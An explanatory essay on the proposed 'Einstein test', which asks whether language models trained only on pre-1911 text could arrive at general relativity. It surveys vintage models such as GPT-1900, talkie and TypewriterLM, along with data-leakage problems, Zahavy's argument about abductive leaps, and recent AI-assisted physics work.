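It is hard to tell whether the recent proofs contain a new idea, partly because current language models were trained on almost everything mathematicians have published. An apparent discovery may come from a forgotten paper, like the solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 found online. Training a model only on text from before a known discovery removes most of this doubt.

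### A library that closes in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers now call this the "Einstein test", and they call models trained only on text written before a chosen date "vintage models".

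A model trained only on text written up to 1911 can't recite general relativity, because nobody had written it down yet. Asking a current model to forget what happened after 1911 is no substitute, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, *Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

The test's results can also be checked against a known answer, which open problems in physics lack. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains, general relativity accounted for a known drift in Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit it. It also predicted that the sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919.

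However, examiners who know the answer can give some of it away. If a model writes 1,000 theories and a modern physicist picks the right one, the physicist has supplied about 10 bits of the solution. In a fair test, the system would have to make the selection itself, for example by checking each theory against Mercury's orbit.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla tried a small version of the idea in April 2026 with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model. His model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes four stages of training. The model first learned from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then from additional physics texts. Next it learned to answer physics questions. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that 19th-century physics can't explain.

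One of these is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A faint violet lamp can free electrons from potassium, but a red lamp can't, however bright it is. This wouldn't be expected if light were simply a wave, because a brighter wave carries more energy. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in packets, and that a packet of red light has too little energy to free an electron. The other problems include the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay.

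The version on the card scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But the prompts supply the observation that contradicts the old physics, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which observations mattered. The rewards could also bring in modern knowledge, since whoever or whatever gives them has to tell promising explanations from poor ones. A model could also learn phrases that earn a reward without being able to calculate anything with them. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that current language models had written, which is another modern influence that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913*.

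### A one-character program

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The cutoff is too late to test whether the model could reach general relativity, but it could still be tested on later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science.

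So far, the researchers have reported a more modest test, in which they gave vintage models a few Python functions as examples and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models trained on web text, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes the message. The model copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. This is weak evidence, because the line it changed contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be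 right a third of the time.

The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of compute. It scored higher than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors. All text from 1930 was on paper, and the usual text-recognition software garbles much of it. With the same compute, a model trained on such text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the test.

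### Old journals with new volumes

Text from after the cutoff also gets into the training data in other ways. talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. An earlier version could name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed.

Luo and colleagues found one cause of such leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters that they released in June 2026. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens covers 1700 to 1913, so its end date is almost ideal for the Einstein test. Yet the model contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers had filtered documents by date, but library records often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass the filter if the journal had started before 1913.

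This kind of leak is especially dangerous for a test about physics. The journal *Annalen der Physik* began in the 1790s and published Einstein's full account of general relativity in 1916, so a filter that dated the paper by the journal's first year would let it through. Leaks are rare in the existing models. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, even the leakiest model showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of them. But they could detect only the leaks they asked about, and one textbook on relativity might be enough to invalidate the test.

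The corpora also leave out things that Einstein had read. TypewriterLM and talkie were trained almost entirely on English text, but much of the important work was in German, including Einstein's own early papers and Bernhard Riemann's mathematics of curved spaces. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus, although some of its books are also about science. Small models tend not to retain concepts this rare, as Huang and colleagues found with their artificial tasks.

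### Too small to fail informatively

No vintage model has produced general relativity, but the existing ones are so weak that this is very little evidence that one couldn't. The table compares three of them. The compute estimates assume six operations per parameter per token and, for GPT-1900 and talkie, a single pass through the training text. The last two columns give accuracy on easier and harder school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

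| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens in training | Training compute | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 140 billion (with repeats) | 6 × 10²¹ | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 55.8% | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scores 77.4% and 51.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vintage models because the questions use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, a model that scores close to chance on school science won't work out later physics, whatever text it was trained on.

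Llama 3.1 405B used about 1,800 times as much training compute as talkie and 84,000 times as much as GPT-1900. Closing this gap would be difficult even with unlimited money, because the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed. Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

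Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the missing text. A program can mark a model's algebra without revealing any physics from after 1911, so a vintage model could practise mathematics far beyond what it learned from its corpus.

A modern twin would also make a failure easier to interpret. If a twin that has read about general relativity can't follow the derivation either, the vintage model probably failed because it was too weak. If the twin can derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but the vintage model never finds those assumptions, the failure would be much more informative. Success would be informative for a model of any size, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data.

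### Zahavy's leap

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that current language models couldn't invent general relativity even with everything Einstein knew, because they lack a necessary kind of reasoning. Zahavy starts from a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist leaps from experience to basic assumptions, works out their consequences by logic, and checks these against experience.

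Zahavy says language models can find patterns in data and are quickly getting better at logical deduction, but they can't invent an explanation for something surprising when no words for that explanation exist yet. This is a form of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that he accepts they can do the ordinary kind, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms.

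According to Zahavy, finding patterns couldn't have led to general relativity because the existing theory had almost no errors to correct. Newton's law of gravity had one known failure, an unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is less than one part in ten million of the distance it travels. Astronomers attributed the drift to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan, a sensible guess because the same reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. Zahavy thinks a system that looked for the simplest description of the data might also have added a planet, because changing how a theory describes space and time makes it more complicated before it makes it simpler.

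Einstein started from what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of an object, the floor accelerates up to meet it, as if the object had fallen. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. In Zahavy's view, Einstein reached this idea by simulating a bodily experience, which a system that handles only text can't do. Zahavy therefore suggests world models, simulated environments in which an AI system could act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

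This may be how Einstein found the principle, but it isn't the only possible way. Newton's equations distinguish between a body's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass, which determines how strongly it resists being moved. A falling body accelerates at

a = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

where g describes the strength of gravity at that place. The two masses are always equal, so every body falls at the same rate g. In a lift that accelerates upwards at g, every released object also appears to fall at g, whatever its mass. The equations for the two cases are the same, and a system that works only with symbols could notice this. It is much harder to see why the match matters. Physicists had known for more than two centuries that the masses were equal, and had built nothing on it.

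### What was already in print

The cutoff date determines which part of Einstein's work the test measures.

| Ingredient | In print by 1900? | In print by 1911? |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's motion has no measurable effect on the speed of light | Yes | Yes |
| All bodies fall at the same rate | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's orbit has an unexplained drift | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann's mathematics of curved spaces | Yes | Yes |
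| Moving clocks run slow, and energy has mass | No | Yes |
| Acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent | No | Yes |
| Gravity is the curvature of space and time | No | No |
| The correct equations for that curvature | No | No |

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and returned to it in 1911. The training text for a model with Hassabis's cutoff could therefore include the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for it. The model would still have to connect gravity with curvature, which Einstein did in 1912, and then find the right equations.

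Zahavy thinks machines could do much of this remaining work. He accepts that a modern language model, given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive the theory. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the correct equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to recover from this mistake, and Zahavy expects current systems to be able to find errors of that kind. Success with a 1911 cutoff would be impressive but wouldn't refute his argument. A cutoff of 1900 or 1904 would test his argument better.

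A 1904 cutoff would show how small a change in the text can separate an old theory from a new concept. Hendrik Lorentz had by then published a formula for time in a moving system:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, v is the speed of the moving system and c is the speed of light. For a clock that moves at 60% of the speed of light, t′ is 0.8 × t, so the clock records eight years while ten pass for the observer. Zahavy reports that Einstein's predecessors, such as Henri Poincaré, called t′ a "fictitious time". Einstein kept the formula and said that t′ was simply time. A model trained to predict physics papers from 1904 could learn to write the formula perfectly without having a reason to reinterpret it.

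### Pressure from contradictions

Zahavy is right that the measurements didn't force anyone to replace Newton's law, but there was a logical reason to do so. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, whereas Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code, but he doubts that it could choose the right new assumptions to resolve them.

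Physicists have often found new concepts by resolving contradictions on paper. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines eight concepts in the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, and finds that four of them arose without any new measurement. For example, physicists proposed that quarks have a property called colour because one known particle would otherwise have broken a basic rule of quantum theory. Experiments confirmed these ideas years or decades later. Such cases count against the view that a new concept must begin with physical sensation, since nobody has ever sensed this property of quarks.

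More than one theory can be consistent, though. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity that were compatible with special relativity and much simpler than Einstein's. The later version was mathematically consistent, but it predicted the wrong drift for Mercury's orbit and no bending of light by gravity. A system that looked only for a consistent theory could have stopped there. Mercury's drift is tiny and gave little reason to look for a new theory of gravity, but checking Nordström's theory against it could have shown that a better one was still needed.

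### Famous episodes in disguise

Researchers can also try to hide a discovery from a model that has read about it. *Null Controls* (October 2026) describes such a test on an open model with 20 billion parameters. The model received two explanations of the same observations and had to pick the reinterpretation, the explanation that changed how physicists described the world. Three of the five episodes came from history, and the researchers made up the other two. To disguise an episode, they replaced every name and symbol with a neutral one, and in some disguised versions they also left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

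| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were remembering the answer rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was the exception, but probably only because the disguise failed, since the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, the model got 17 of the 48 disguised trials right, or 35%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

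The sample is very small. The 60 trials are 12 repeats of five questions, so they show how consistently the model answered those five but very little about how it would answer others. Memory also poorly explains the results on the invented episodes, which had no history to remember, yet names raised the score on them from 25% to 83%. Meaningful names may help a model reason about a problem, as they help people, so removing them may make the problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

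*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a related method, turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. Any such test is difficult to build for relativity, because a model can recognize the theory from its equations. A vintage model can be given the problem undisguised, because its training text predates the discovery.

### Who chooses the question?

Current models are much better at physics than the vintage ones, so they offer a better test of Zahavy's claim about deduction. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. The news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) adds that in several cases physicists marked the model wrong, then found that the mistake was their own. However, the problems tested known methods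 and didn't require a new theory.

An earlier case came closer to a discovery. Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, brought OpenAI a problem that he and his colleagues had been unable to make progress on. It concerned gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger said that for a moment it felt like working with "a creative person". But he had deliberately chosen a problem that physicists understood well enough to state clearly.

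Several physicists think machines still can't make this choice. John Sous, of Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, he says that interesting physics begins with something confusing, for which somebody has to build a model. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, Suvrat Raju says that current systems lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth studying. The Einstein test could measure taste only if the prompt didn't mention gravity, because asking a model for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity gives it the question that Einstein had to choose for himself.

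The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran has since worked with GPT-6 Astra on a problem with no known answer. In November 2026 he published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, on which the model had used about 400 million tokens. He claims that the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems the AI had introduced, and that the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Physicists already knew both the formula and the equations, and nobody yet has the data to test the theory's new ideas.
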